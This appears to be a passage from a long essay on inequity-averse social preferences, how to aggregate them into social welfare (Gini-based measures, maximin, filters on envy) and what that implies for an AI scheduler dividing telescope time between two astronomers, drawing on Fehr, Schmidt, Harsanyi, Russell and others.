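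### Types of people

Fehr and Schmidt ended their 2009 reply by calling for research on how many people have each kind of social preference. One method is a finite mixture model, which sorts people into a few types and estimates each type's size and parameters together. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk used it on students in a 2019 article. In one of their estimates, 40.5 percent of participants have an α of −0.159, 47.4 percent have −0.065 and 12.1 percent have 0.437. Most participants would therefore like someone who is already ahead of them to gain more, while about one in eight has an aversion to being behind that is almost as strong as the pooled average. The mean across the three types is −0.042, which does not describe the first or last group.

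The general population looks very different. For *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (2024), Epper, Senn and Fehr had 815 Swiss adults and 65 students in Zurich divide money between themselves and a stranger. Each person made twelve decisions with seven options each. In some decisions they could pay to raise the other person's payoff, and in others to lower it. An algorithm grouped people by their choices, with no preset number of groups.

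Epper and colleagues also classified people in nine other data sets, based on a series of choices between an equal and an unequal division. The table gives the percentage of each type. "Inequality averse" people have positive α and β, "altruistic" people don't mind being behind but help those who have less, and "envious" people dislike others' gains even when ahead.

| Sample | Inequality averse | Altruistic | Envious | Selfish |
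|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss adults | 51 | 34 | – | 15 |
| Zurich students | – | 41 | – | 55 |
| Five other student samples | 7–12 | 28–50 | 2–10 | 29–58 |
| Danish adults | 23 | 47 | 9 | 20 |
| US adults | 42 | 28 | 8 | 17 |
| German adults, 2016 | 65 | 13 | 14 | 5 |

The largest group among Swiss adults doesn't appear among the Zurich students. If the students had been like other adults, Epper and colleagues would have expected at least 20 of them to mostly choose equal payoffs, but only one did. Fehr and Charness conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority, which fits all the national samples here but not the Zurich students.

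Age seems to explain much of the difference. Among the Swiss adults, the average α of people aged 65 and over was about three times that of people aged 18 to 25. University graduates also had a lower α. The Zurich students had an α of around zero, about 0.6 lower than other people their age. Income made no clear difference.

The shares are probably more reliable than the parameter values. The average β that Epper and colleagues estimate for young non-students is slightly above 1, a value that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. The equal division was also halfway along each range of options, so some people who clicked the middle without much thought may have been classified as inequality averse. But the other test had no middle option, and it shows the same contrast between students and everyone else.

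Nunnari and Pozzi, by contrast, found no significant difference between students and other people. They estimate that α is 0.10 higher among non-students, with a margin of error of about ±0.35, so they could have missed a sizable difference. They were also comparing studies that used different tasks, whereas Epper and colleagues gave both groups the same one. The direct comparison is better evidence, but it doesn't show how far the result extends beyond the countries in the table. Even between Denmark and Germany, which are neighbors, the share of inequality-averse people differs almost threefold.

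People's preferences seem fairly stable over time. Epper and colleagues cite two studies that measured them up to three years apart, one of which is *The fundamental properties, stability and predictive power of distributional preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023). The weak results of Blanco and colleagues don't contradict this, because they compared different games played on the same day. Tom might answer a list of payoffs in much the same way three years from now, but his answers might still poorly predict which ultimatum offers he would refuse tomorrow.

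### What one average hides

A learner that assumes everyone has the average α of 0.85 will predict, leaving random error aside, that all responders reject an offer of 31 percent of the sum and accept an offer of 32 percent. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, no one has the average α, and 60 percent of people accept both offers while 40 percent reject both.

Very different populations can also have nearly the same average α, so a learner that stored only the average could hardly distinguish them. The two types in the contract papers average 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the original four types, but the share of selfish people is twice as large. In the contract papers' population, 60 percent of responders would accept an offer of a fifth of the sum, compared with 30 percent in the original population.

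With enough data, a learner can estimate the types and which one each person probably belongs to. If it had only a few choices from Tom, it would rely on data from people who chose similarly, and with more choices it could rely on his own. This helps only if the data include people like him. A scheduler trained on the choices of university students would estimate an α near zero and might not find an inequality-averse type, even if half of the astronomers who later used the system belonged to it.

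## Adding up inequity-averse utilities

Even a scheduler that knew every astronomer's α and β would need a rule for combining their utilities. The examples so far have added them up. In *Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index*, Schmidt and Wichardt (2018) worked out what this rule implies for a society of people with Fehr–Schmidt preferences. Their result depends only on average income, the two parameters and the Gini index, a measure of inequality that the UN, the World Bank and the OECD report for most countries.

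### From pairs of people to the Gini index

The Gini index averages the gaps between people's incomes and divides the result by twice the average income μ:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\mu}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person out of many has all the income. If Ana has twenty hours and Tom has ten, the coefficient is one sixth.

Schmidt and Wichardt assume that everyone has the same α and β. Take any two people in a group of $n$, and let the gap between them be $d$. The poorer one loses $\alpha d/(n-1)$ because of this gap and the richer one loses $\beta d/(n-1)$, so together they lose $(\alpha+\beta)d/(n-1)$. If $D$ is the sum of the gaps over all pairs, average utility is

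$$W = \mu - \frac{(\alpha+\beta)\,D}{n(n-1)}$$

The double sum in the Gini index counts each pair twice, so $D = n^2\mu G$. Substituting this gives

$$W = \mu\left[1-(\alpha+\beta)\,G\,\frac{n}{n-1}\right]$$

In a large society $n/(n-1)$ is almost 1, which leaves

$$W \approx \mu\,[1-(\alpha+\beta)\,G]$$

In 1976, Amartya Sen proposed the measure $\mu(1-G)$, which is the same formula with α + β equal to 1. Schmidt and Wichardt present their derivation as giving Sen's measure the foundation in individual preferences that it had lacked.

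They justify using the same α and β for everyone with an argument by John Harsanyi, who imagined people judging a society without knowing which position in it they would have. Harsanyi thought their preferences would then converge. Participants in experiments usually know whether they are ahead or behind, so their average α and β may not be the values on which people would converge.

Schmidt and Wichardt also caution that Fehr and Schmidt's utility function is a simplification, probably meant to explain patterns in individual behavior and not to be added up across a society. They expect any precise measure of welfare to need more calibration and testing.

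### Only the sum of α and β matters

A society in which people mind only being behind, with an α of 0.5, has the same welfare function as one in which they mind only being ahead, with a β of 0.5. Schmidt and Wichardt call this an artefact of the simple utility function and expect the true trade-off to be more complex. Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, follows an earlier idea of Sen's in treating the Gini index as a ratio of income-based stress to total income. The resulting welfare function has separate weights for income and stress. The Gini index is therefore compatible with quite different accounts of who minds inequality.

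A designer who sets α to zero therefore weakens the concern for equality without removing it. With the averages that Nunnari and Pozzi report, α + β falls from 0.798 to 0.331. To see what this changes, suppose the system can move telescope time from Ana to Tom while she is ahead, but some of it gets lost on the way. An hour of hers counts for $1-(\alpha+\beta)$ in the total and an hour of his for $1+(\alpha+\beta)$. The move is worthwhile if the fraction that reaches Tom is above

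$$\frac{1-(\alpha+\beta)}{1+(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With both parameters, the system would take an hour from Ana even if Tom received only seven minutes of it. With β alone, he would have to receive thirty minutes. If no time is lost in the transfer, both versions equalize their hours.

### When the richest person's income counts against welfare

If the richest person gains one unit, that person's utility rises by only 1 − β. Everyone else falls one unit further behind and loses α/(n − 1), which adds up to α however large the group is. Total utility therefore changes by 1 − (α + β). If α + β is above 1, the system can raise total utility by destroying some of the richest person's income.

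Other people near the top can have negative weights too. If $i$ is a person's rank, counting from the poorest, the weight on that person's income in the total is

$$1+(\alpha+\beta)\,\frac{n+1-2i}{n-1}$$

With the averages from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population, which sum to 1.165, this is negative for about the richest 7 percent of a large society. The problem also arises with other utility functions. In *Measuring future grandparents preferences equality and relative standing*, Daruvala used choices between hypothetical societies to measure how much people care about equality and relative income. In a utilitarian calculation based on the results, extra income could lower social welfare even at incomes far from extreme.

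A benefit that many people share is easier to justify than one that goes to a single person. In a large group of equals, giving a fraction $p$ of them the same extra amount lowers total utility only if α + β is above $1/(1-p)$. If α + β is 1.165, a system that maximizes total utility would not give extra hours to one astronomer in a hundred but would give them to one in five, because each recipient would then be level with more of the group.

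### The ten spare hours

Leaving the telescope idle gives Ana and Tom ten hours each and a total utility of 20. If Ana gets the spare hours, the total is

$$(20-10\beta)+(10-10\alpha) = 30-10(\alpha+\beta)$$

so the system gives her the hours if α + β is below 1. The estimates from the previous section lead to different decisions.

| Parameter values | α + β | Total utility if Ana gets the hours | Decision |
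|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 averages | 1.165 | 18.35 | Idle |
| Weighted averages from strategic games | 1.06 | 19.40 | Idle |
| Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled averages | 0.798 | 22.02 | Ana |
| Weighted averages from individual decisions | 0.61 | 23.90 | Ana |
| Pooled β alone | 0.331 | 26.69 | Ana |

The formula is linear, so a compromise such as giving Ana four or five of the hours can't score higher than the better of the two extremes. A small change in the parameters can switch the decision from giving her all ten hours to giving her none. Even with the pooled estimates, the two true averages would sum to slightly more than 1 if both were at the top of their 95 percent intervals.

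The rule also has an odd feature that averages hide. A colleague who feels uneasy about being ahead is much less likely to get the hours than one who doesn't care. If people differ, the decision depends on the sum of Tom's α and Ana's β. Suppose Tom is drawn at random from the 1999 population. If Ana is selfish, with a β of 0, the system refuses her the hours only when Tom's α is 4, which happens 10 percent of the time. If her β is 0.6, it refuses her 70 percent of the time.

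The choice in the table assumes that nobody can move the hours Ana and Tom already have. If Ana can give Tom five of her ordinary hours and use the ten spare ones herself, both end up with fifteen. This is the best schedule whenever α + β is positive, whereas a system that only counted total hours would rate it the same as giving Ana twenty and Tom ten. Gallice (2007), in *Some Social Welfare Implications of Behavioral Preferences*, considers a planner who divides a fixed amount of a resource among claimants with Fehr–Schmidt preferences. An equal split is best whether the planner maximizes the sum of utilities, maximizes the lowest utility or looks for an efficient division in which nobody envies anyone else, so the planner doesn't need to know the claimants' parameters.

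Similarly, a planner who adds up ordinary utilities gives income to whoever gets the most utility from it, but Stark, Kobus and Jakubek (2012), in *A concern about low relative income, and the alignment of utilitarianism*, find that the same planner chooses equal incomes if people mind falling behind. In such cases, inequity aversion need not waste anything, unlike in the original telescope example.

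### Maximizing the lowest utility

Many designers would rather protect the person who is worst off than maximize a total. They could have the system maximize the lowest utility. If the telescope is idle, each astronomer's utility is 10. If Ana gets the hours, her utility is 20 − 10β, which is above 10 because β is below 1, and Tom's is 10 − 10α, which is below 10 for any positive α. The system therefore leaves the telescope idle even if α is only 0.01, and β does not affect the decision.

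The size of the benefit doesn't matter either. The system would still refuse if Ana could use a thousand spare hours. If a hundred astronomers could each gain ten hours and only Tom gained nothing, the gift would raise total utility by almost a thousand units at ordinary values of α and β. A system that maximizes the lowest utility would refuse it, because Tom's utility would fall.

None of this would happen if the rule applied to hours instead of utilities. Tom has ten hours either way, so the lowest number of hours is the same. Many versions of the rule then break the tie in favor of the next-worst-off person, which would give Ana the hours. *Fair social orderings with other-regarding preferences* examines rules of this kind and finds that a planner who wants to equalize resources can sometimes ignore how people feel about each other's shares, but must consider those feelings when moving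 away from equality of resources.

If some of Ana's ordinary hours can be moved, the system can use them to compensate Tom. With an α of 0.467, about 2.4 hours would leave him as well off as he was with the telescope idle, and Ana would still gain a great deal. The same α makes about $2.40 the smallest offer he would accept out of ten dollars. The system would keep moving hours past that point, until both had fifteen.

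Without such transfers, the rule can select a schedule that gives both of them fewer hours. Suppose the only alternatives are six hours each, or ten for Tom and twenty for Ana. Tom's utility is 5.33 in the unequal schedule and 6 in the equal one, so the system chooses six hours each. The unequal schedule has the higher sum of utilities, 22.02 compared with 12.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers usually object to such results with what Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be good in one way, even if it did nothing for the blind, which many people find absurd.

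The objection is that egalitarians' view implies that something about the result of levelling down is good, when nothing is. Replying that levelling down would be worse overall doesn't answer this. Parfit already accepts that most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can oppose blinding anyone. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), he says that the objection has considerable force but isn't decisive.

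A system whose α + β is between 0 and 1 resembles these moderate egalitarians. It wouldn't destroy ten of Ana's twenty hours, but at the pooled values it would count their destruction as a loss of only 2.02. If α + β were above 1, it would destroy them.

However, a utilitarian can reasonably reply that Parfit's numbers stand for how well off people are, not for resources. If α measures a real loss to Tom, then taking away Ana's extra hours makes him better off, so this isn't a case in which nobody benefits. With the 1999 averages, he gains 8.5 and she loses 6.85, so their total welfare rises even though the telescope stands idle. Someone who adds up such utilities doesn't have to believe that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit lists envy among the effects of inequality, and people can object to that effect without being egalitarians.

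The reply depends on the assumption that Tom is really worse off. Parfit considers the claim that inequality is bad for those who have less, and argues that it isn't bad for people if others become better off without their knowledge. The Fehr–Schmidt formula implies the opposite, because it lowers Tom's utility by the same amount whether or not he knows about Ana's schedule. One could change the model to count only the gaps he knows about, but then a system maximizing total utility could increase that total by hiding the schedule from him.

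Tom could also lose something more tangible. If he and Ana are competing for one job and the committee will hire whoever has more results, her extra hours reduce his chances even if he doesn't envy her. Telescope time is here a positional good, meaning that its value to him depends on how much he has relative to others. *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014) explains Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's argument that levelling down such goods can benefit the people with less, which doesn't depend on envy. *More on Positional Goods* (2004) adds fair competition as a possible justification for levelling down.

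Freiman doubts that this supports much levelling down in practice. He imagines a policy that levels down education, opening five jobs to less educated people but preventing the creation of six others they could have had. An idle telescope could do similar harm if fewer discoveries meant less funding and fewer jobs at the observatory. A designer can represent this kind of loss directly, as a change in Tom's chance of getting a job. If a learner records it as α instead, the system will keep withholding hours from Ana after the job is filled.

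### Counting inequality twice

A planner may want to give extra weight to people with low utility. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) uses a standard function for this, in which the social value of another unit of utility falls as a person's utility rises. The parameter η measures the planner's own inequality aversion and sets how fast that value falls. At η = 0 the planner adds utilities, and at η = 1 in effect multiplies them.

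The table shows both rules applied first to the astronomers' hours and then to their Fehr–Schmidt utilities at the pooled averages. Each cell compares giving Ana the hours with leaving the telescope idle.

| Planner's rule | Applied to hours | Applied to Fehr–Schmidt utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Add (η = 0) | 30 against 20: Ana | 22.02 against 20: Ana |
| Multiply (η = 1) | 200 against 100: Ana | 89 against 100: idle |

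Neither the astronomers' dislike of inequality nor the planner's is enough to stop the gift, but together they are. The Fehr–Schmidt formula lowers Tom's utility to 5.33 because of the gap, although he still has ten hours. The planner then gives his loss extra weight because of that lower utility.

This isn't always a mistake. A planner can make two separate judgments, that Tom suffers from being behind and that suffering matters more when it happens to people who are badly off. The planner double counts if the penalty represents the same dislike of inequality that is already in the utilities. Gallice notes that Fehr–Schmidt utilities already contain a concern for equity, which is why all three rules in his paper lead to equal shares. A designer who takes α and β from one set of experiments and fits η to people's judgments about fair divisions could easily include that concern twice.

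*Measure of Morality* (2025) considers a different penalty, which multiplies total utility by $1-\lambda G$. When the planner applies this penalty to hours, λ has to exceed 2 for the telescope to stay idle, but a λ of 0.36 is enough when the planner applies it to the Fehr–Schmidt utilities.

*Measure of Morality* also shows why the choice of inequality measure matters. With the variance in place of the Gini index and λ = 1, a group where one person has 2 and five have 1 scores 6.03, slightly better than the 6 for a group where all six have 1. If everyone has ten times as much, the unequal group scores about −902 and the equal group 60. A scheduler with this penalty could change its decision because someone entered the hours as minutes. The Gini index avoids this problem because it is a ratio, so the units cancel.

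### Comparing Tom's utility with Ana's

Adding utilities also assumes that a unit of Tom's utility is worth as much as a unit of Ana's. Their choices can't establish this. If the learner multiplied Tom's utility function by three and divided his λ, the reliability parameter of the logistic model, by three, it would predict the same choices. His α would still be 0.467, but Ana's extra hours would lower his utility by 14 units instead of 4.67.

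This problem is easy to miss in the Fehr–Schmidt formula because everyone has a weight of 1 on their own payoff. For telescope time, this assumes that an hour is worth the same to both astronomers. If it is worth more than about 1.43 times as much to Tom as to Ana, his loss exceeds her gain of 6.69 and the system leaves the telescope idle, even at the pooled averages. A learner that skipped this normalization and added up the raw scores from its choice model would give more weight to people who answered consistently than to those who answered erratically, because those scores include λ.

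Maximizing the lowest utility requires the system to compare people's utility levels as well as their gains. Adding a constant to Ana's utility doesn't change any of her choices. But if her life is going badly for other reasons and her utility is 12 units lower in both cases, she has −2 with an idle telescope and 4.69 with the extra hours. She is the worst-off person either way, so the system now gives her the hours, which it previously withheld for any positive α.

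Some other kind of evidence has to supply the common scale. *What is the public's social welfare function?* relies on people's reports of how satisfied they are with their lives. It concedes that these reports aren't perfectly comparable between people, but argues that they must be substantially comparable because they correlate with people's circumstances and behavior. That argument doesn't carry over to utilities fitted to choices in games, which aren't designed to measure satisfaction. But an observatory could ask both astronomers how satisfied they are before and after a change in the schedule. If Tom's answer hardly changed when Ana got more hours, 4.67 would be a poor estimate of his loss, even if his α predicted his choices well.

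## The case for leaving envy out, and the case against

Suppose the observatory finds that Tom is unhappy when Ana gets the spare hours, and that his loss is as large as his α implies. It could still decide that this unhappiness shouldn't affect the schedule. John Harsanyi, whose thought experiment about judging a society from an unknown position appeared in the previous section, believed that some preferences, including those based on envy, give other people no reason to satisfy them.

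### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi was a utilitarian who held that people's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, except when those preferences rest on mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug because he wrongly believes it is the best one. The man's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the facts, is for the drug that works. Envy need not involve any mistake, since Tom can know everything about the schedule and still mind it. Harsanyi therefore needed a separate rule to exclude "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

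Harsanyi, whom *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes at length on this point, argued that a utilitarian cares about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone. Goodwill towards Tom is a reason to help him get what he wants, but it can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana out of ill will, because she is a member of the same moral community. Tom remains a member too, so his wish for more telescope time counts in full, and only the hostile part of his preferences is ignored.

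This argument works better for sadism than for inequity aversion, because a sadist wants someone to suffer, while Tom may wish Ana no harm and would be happy if they had fifteen hours each. But when he is behind and the spare hours can't go to him, the Fehr–Schmidt formula puts a negative weight on Ana's hours, and the system can satisfy that part of his preferences only by keeping hours from her. Harsanyi's rule removes the negative weight, no matter how generous Tom is when he is ahead.

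### How much to filter out

The philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". He proposed input filters, which exclude certain classes of preference when a planner adds up utilities. In a scheduling system, the filter would sit between the learned utilities and the objective the system maximizes, so the system could still use Tom's α to predict what he will accept. Goodin thought a planner could justify the filter from within the procedure, because someone who adds up preferences out of equal concern for everybody already has a reason to reject preferences that conflict with that concern.

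The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted a much broader filter. He separated personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He would ignore all external preferences, including kind ones, because otherwise a person's chances depend on how much others like that person. That would remove both α and β. Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, but still favors the exclusion because an impartial observer wouldn't give weight to partial concern for others. Harsanyi at first kept altruistic preferences but later agreed with Dworkin.

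The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, distinguishes a "minding" effect, in which another person's situation changes how someone feels, from a "concerning" effect, in which it changes only what they would choose. Ng counts minding effects and ignores concerning effects. To see why, suppose one person cares only about their own welfare, and a second person's utility is their own welfare plus half of the first person's. Policy X gives them welfare of 2 and 7, and policy Y gives them 6 and 2. X has the higher total welfare, 9 compared with 8. If the planner adds utilities instead, Y has the higher total, 11 compared with 10, because the first person's welfare counts one and a half times.

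Unfelt ill will would have the opposite effect. If the second person's utility fell by half of the first person's welfare, the first person's welfare would count only half. Ng thinks feelings are different. If one of two strangers has to die and only one has a loving family, most people would hope the other is chosen, because then fewer people will grieve. Counting that grief doesn't count anyone's welfare twice. By the same reasoning, a planner should count Tom's envy if it makes him miserable, but Harsanyi's rule forbids this.

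Choices alone don't usually reveal which effect is at work. Ng shows that one can occur without the other by imagining a devil who makes you press one of two buttons. One gives you a slightly better life and sends everyone else to hell, and the other gives everyone a good life. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't affect your future happiness, but most people would still spare the others. A learner could use a milder version of this test. If Tom would pay to reduce the hours of an astronomer whose schedule he will never see, the payment reflects something other than how he expects to feel.

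The choice of filter can determine whether the telescope stands idle. The table uses an α of 0.75 for Tom and a β of 0.331 for Ana. Leaving the telescope idle gives a total of 20.

| What the system counts | Total if Ana gets the hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both α and β | 19.19 | Idle |
| β only, as in Harsanyi's earlier view | 26.69 | Ana |
| Neither, as Dworkin proposed | 30 | Ana |
| Only what each of them feels, as Ng proposed | 19.19 to 30 | Depends on the feelings |

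If Ana fully feels her discomfort at being ahead, Ng's rule leaves the telescope idle only when Tom feels at least 90% of the loss his α implies.

### Russell's caring factors

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, applies Harsanyi's exclusion to machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a robot that learns what Alice and Bob want and tries to help them both. Each person's utility is their own well-being, $w$, plus a caring factor, $C$, times the other person's well-being:

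$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B \qquad U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\,w_A$$

The robot maximizes the sum, which is

$$(1+C_{BA})\,w_A + (1+C_{AB})\,w_B$$

The robot therefore gives Alice's well-being more weight the more Bob cares about her. If Bob is kind and Alice is selfish, the robot will typically leave Bob with less than Alice. Russell concedes that this may look grossly unfair, but points out that Bob is content with it in this model, as he might be if Alice were his newborn daughter. If Bob resented the result, he would need a different utility function.

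A negative caring factor means that Alice is happier when Bob is worse off, even if she gains nothing else. Russell thinks such preferences are common and come less from sadism than from envy and pride (pleasure in being ahead). He recalls a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was fairly happy because his neighbor had lost his own wife and all his children.

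Envy works like a negative caring factor because lowering Alice's well-being narrows the gap that bothers Bob. The factor is the Fehr–Schmidt weight on the other person's payoff divided by the weight on one's own. It equals $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for someone who is behind and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ for someone who is ahead. With the average values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that Nunnari and Pozzi report, the same person has a caring factor of −0.32 when behind and 0.49 when ahead.

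In the book, Russell suggests that machines might give "little or no weight" to envy and pride. A slide in *Provably Beneficial AI* proposes to zero them out. The difference between little weight and none can matter a lot in a large group. Suppose each of Ana's colleagues has a caring factor of −0.32 towards her and the robot counts only a tenth of it. With 32 such colleagues, the negative weights total more than 1 in magnitude, and the robot's objective would favor making Ana worse off. Chang likewise argues that however steeply a planner discounts hatred of a minority, a large enough majority can outweigh the victims. The Fehr–Schmidt formula avoids this problem for envy by dividing each person's α by the number of other people in the group.

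Setting negative factors to zero also removes only half of the unfairness. The robot would no longer reward Bob for envying Alice, but it would still give him less for being kind to her. Dworkin's broader filter would correct both problems.

Developers could instead filter the training data. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests removing human feedback that might teach a system to want to frustrate others, because a system trained to imitate people who retaliate could become spiteful itself. Russell's robot, by contrast, learns what people want without adopting their motives. If developers removed Tom's refusals from a scheduler's training data, they would also lose evidence of what he will accept.

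### Telling envy from a lack of care

Russell raises two difficulties with his proposal. One is that envy offsets caring, so an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him may look like one who cares only a little and has no envy. A learner can use the Fehr–Schmidt weights to tell the two apart if it sees choices made both when Alice has more than Bob and when she has less. The table shows the weight each Alice puts on Bob's payoff, where the weights on her payoff and Bob's add up to 1.

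| Alice's position | Caring but envious | Cares a little, no envy |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of Bob | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Behind Bob | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a learner fits a single caring factor to an even mix of choices, some made when Alice is ahead of Bob and some when she is behind. It could give the same value to an envious Alice and one without envy, even though they behave very differently. When ahead, the envious Alice will give up a dollar if Bob gains at least $1.50, while the other will do so only if he gains at least $9. When behind, the envious Alice will pay a dollar to make Bob lose $6 or more, while the other never pays to make him lose anything.

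This solves Russell's problem only if Alice feels no pride. Let $c$ be how much she cares about Bob, $e$ her envy when she is behind and $p$ her pride when she is ahead. If these effects are additive, her weight on Bob's payoff is $c-e$ when she is behind and $c-p$ when she is ahead. The learner then has two measurements for three unknowns. An Alice with $c=0.4$ and both $e$ and $p$ equal to 0.3 has a weight of 0.1 in each position, just like the Alice who cares a little ($c=0.1$) and has no envy or pride. The learner can't distinguish between them from any choices they make between payoffs for themselves and Bob.

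The same arithmetic complicates the filter, because α equals $e-c$ and so measures envy after subtracting care. If the envious Alice in the table has no pride, her care is 0.4 and her envy is 0.6, although her α is only 0.2. Setting α to zero would give Bob's payoff a weight of zero when she is behind, while removing only her envy would give it a weight of 0.4. The weight of 0.4 is correct only if she cares as much about people who have more than she does as about people who have less. Many of the students in Charness and Rabin's experiments seemed to care particularly about whoever had least. If Alice is like them, 0.4 would be too high.

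Russell's other difficulty is that relative standing may be essential to self-esteem. People judge themselves partly by their position in a group and by their group's position among others. A machine that ignored relative standing might damage something people need for self-respect, even if it correctly identified the preference as envy.

### Why resentment might count

Several philosophers and economists think a planner should take such losses seriously, and Weinzierl (2016) collects their arguments in *A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules*. In the most direct of these, R. M. Hare says that envy may be a sin, but its existence is a fact that moral thinking has to deal with. If Tom will suffer, a utilitarian who leaves out his suffering has miscalculated the schedule's consequences.

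Eric Rakowski thinks that utilitarianism abandons its motivating idea if it ignores preferences about other people. On the version of that idea that Chang discusses, the right principles are those that self-interested people would choose if they didn't know their own desires and abilities. Harsanyi himself had derived utilitarianism from a premise of this kind in 1953. People choosing this way would know they might turn out to be Tom, and would want some protection against feeling as he does. Chang responds by starting instead from an observer with equal concern for everyone. That makes excluding these preferences consistent, but it gives up an argument for utilitarianism that many people find attractive.

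Marc Fleurbaey doubts that resentment is a defect. He has described the usual practice of ignoring jealousy and altruism, but in 2012 he argued for accepting that people may reasonably care about every aspect of their relative position. He sees "nothing pathological" in people resenting a low position that they think undermines their dignity. If the observatory always gave spare hours to senior staff, a junior astronomer who resented it might be objecting to being treated as less important. Harsanyi's list would exclude that complaint along with malice, because resentment is on the list.

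In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls separates envy from resentment. He describes envy as people's willingness to deprive others of their greater benefits even if doing so leaves them worse off too. Resentment is a moral feeling, and people who express it must be able to explain why an arrangement is unjust or how someone has wronged them. Rawls leaves envy out when he asks which principles of justice people would choose. He then checks whether a society that follows those principles would produce much of what he calls excusable envy. Envy is excusable when someone's position damages their self-respect so badly that nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. Rawls treats widespread excusable envy as a sign that something may be wrong with the society's institutions.

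A fitted α can't distinguish among these cases. The participants at Warwick who burned gifts that others had received much more readily than others' winnings seem at least partly to have resented an unfair advantage. A learner would record this resentment as envy, so a filter that removed everything recorded as envy would also remove a legitimate complaint.

These arguments support Tom less than one might expect. Hare adds that if there are good arguments for an inequality, there are equally good arguments for suppressing the envy it causes. Nobody else can use the hours, which is a good argument for giving them to Ana. The position of her star also has no bearing on Tom's worth as an astronomer, so the schedule gives him little reason to feel slighted. His α would deserve more weight if the observatory had favored Ana for years, or if Tom had so little telescope time that his colleagues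 no longer took him seriously.

### Setting envy aside in practice

The legal economist Louis Kaplow takes a middle position. As Weinzierl quotes him, he finds it hard to identify a convincing reason for ignoring certain preferences "as a matter of first principles", but he adds that it may be good policy to set aside negative preferences such as envy. On this view, whether to count Tom's envy depends on what happens when institutions respond to it.

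Including envy in the objective could have bad effects. Robert Nozick thought that people who no longer differ in income will envy each other more for something else, so removing one gap may not reduce total envy. Elizabeth Anderson argued that acknowledging envy makes envious people feel worthless. In a scheduling system, people could also exaggerate their envy. If Tom learns that Ana loses hours whenever he says he envies her, he has a reason to say so even if he doesn't.

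Preferences may also change. Kaplow and Steven Shavell suggest that policies which go against people's current preferences can change those preferences, and that this may raise welfare. Russell similarly hopes that people who deal with altruistic machines every day might become less envious. Chang objects that the case against persecuting a minority shouldn't depend on whether the majority's hatred would fade. The objection is serious for hatred but matters less for telescope time, where a temporary mistake leaves Tom somewhat unhappy and Ana with fewer observations. The observatory could give Ana the hours for a season and see whether Tom's unhappiness lasts.

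Ng ends up close to Kaplow, although he starts from happiness. He would count felt envy in principle, but accepts that planners may have to ignore many such feelings because they are hard to measure and counting them has undesirable side effects. Thomas Nagel goes further. He accepts that status inequalities cause a good deal of pain, but thinks a decent society shouldn't weigh this pain against the pursuit of what is best. For Nagel, proof that Tom's unhappiness was severe and permanent would not be enough to justify counting it.

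### Filters that everyone would reject

A filter can also lead to a schedule that nobody wants. Suppose both astronomers have ten hours, and the system could instead give Ana nineteen and Tom two. A system that ignores α and β and just adds up hours would choose the second schedule, by 21 to 20. But if Ana's β is 0.6, her utility falls from 10 to 8.8, so both would rather keep the equal schedule. Choosing the second schedule violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, a planner should too.

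This problem comes from ignoring β. If two people each have an α of at least zero and a β between 0 and 1, a system that drops only α and adds the remaining utilities never overrules a preference they share. Chang's more general solution is to give the Pareto principle priority and apply the filter only when people disagree. The system would then keep the equal schedule in this example, but it would still give Ana the ten spare hours in the original case, because she wants them and Tom objects.

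Fair social orderings rank allocations by explicit principles of fairness instead of by adding up utilities. Economists who study them look for rankings that satisfy a principle of equality and respect unanimous preferences, including preferences about what others have. These rankings typically give priority to the worst-off person and, if there is a tie, compare the next-worst-off people.

A planner therefore has to decide what makes someone worst off. If the measure is hours, the ranking doesn't depend on α or β. The planner gives Ana the spare hours, as explained in the previous section, and rejects the schedule of nineteen and two. With two people who have Fehr–Schmidt preferences, the planner never overrules a preference they share, even without knowing how either of them feels. The drawback is that whoever has least gets extreme priority. The planner wouldn't take one minute from Tom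 even if Ana gained a thousand hours.

A planner who wants to measure how people fare by their own standards needs to know about their feelings. One method, which goes back to work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in the 1970s, finds the equal division that a person would consider exactly as good as the actual one. Treibich (2019), *Welfare Egalitarianism with Other-Regarding Preferences*, belongs to the same literature. A person's Fehr–Schmidt utility already equals their share in that equal division, because an equal division leaves no gap to subtract. For example, Tom's utility of 5.33 when Ana has twenty hours means that he would find 5.33 hours each just as good. The planner therefore has a common scale and doesn't need to compare how strongly the two astronomers feel. But a system that used this scale to protect the worst-off person would still leave the telescope idle, because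 it would maximize the lowest Fehr–Schmidt utility.

### Counting the preferences people actually have

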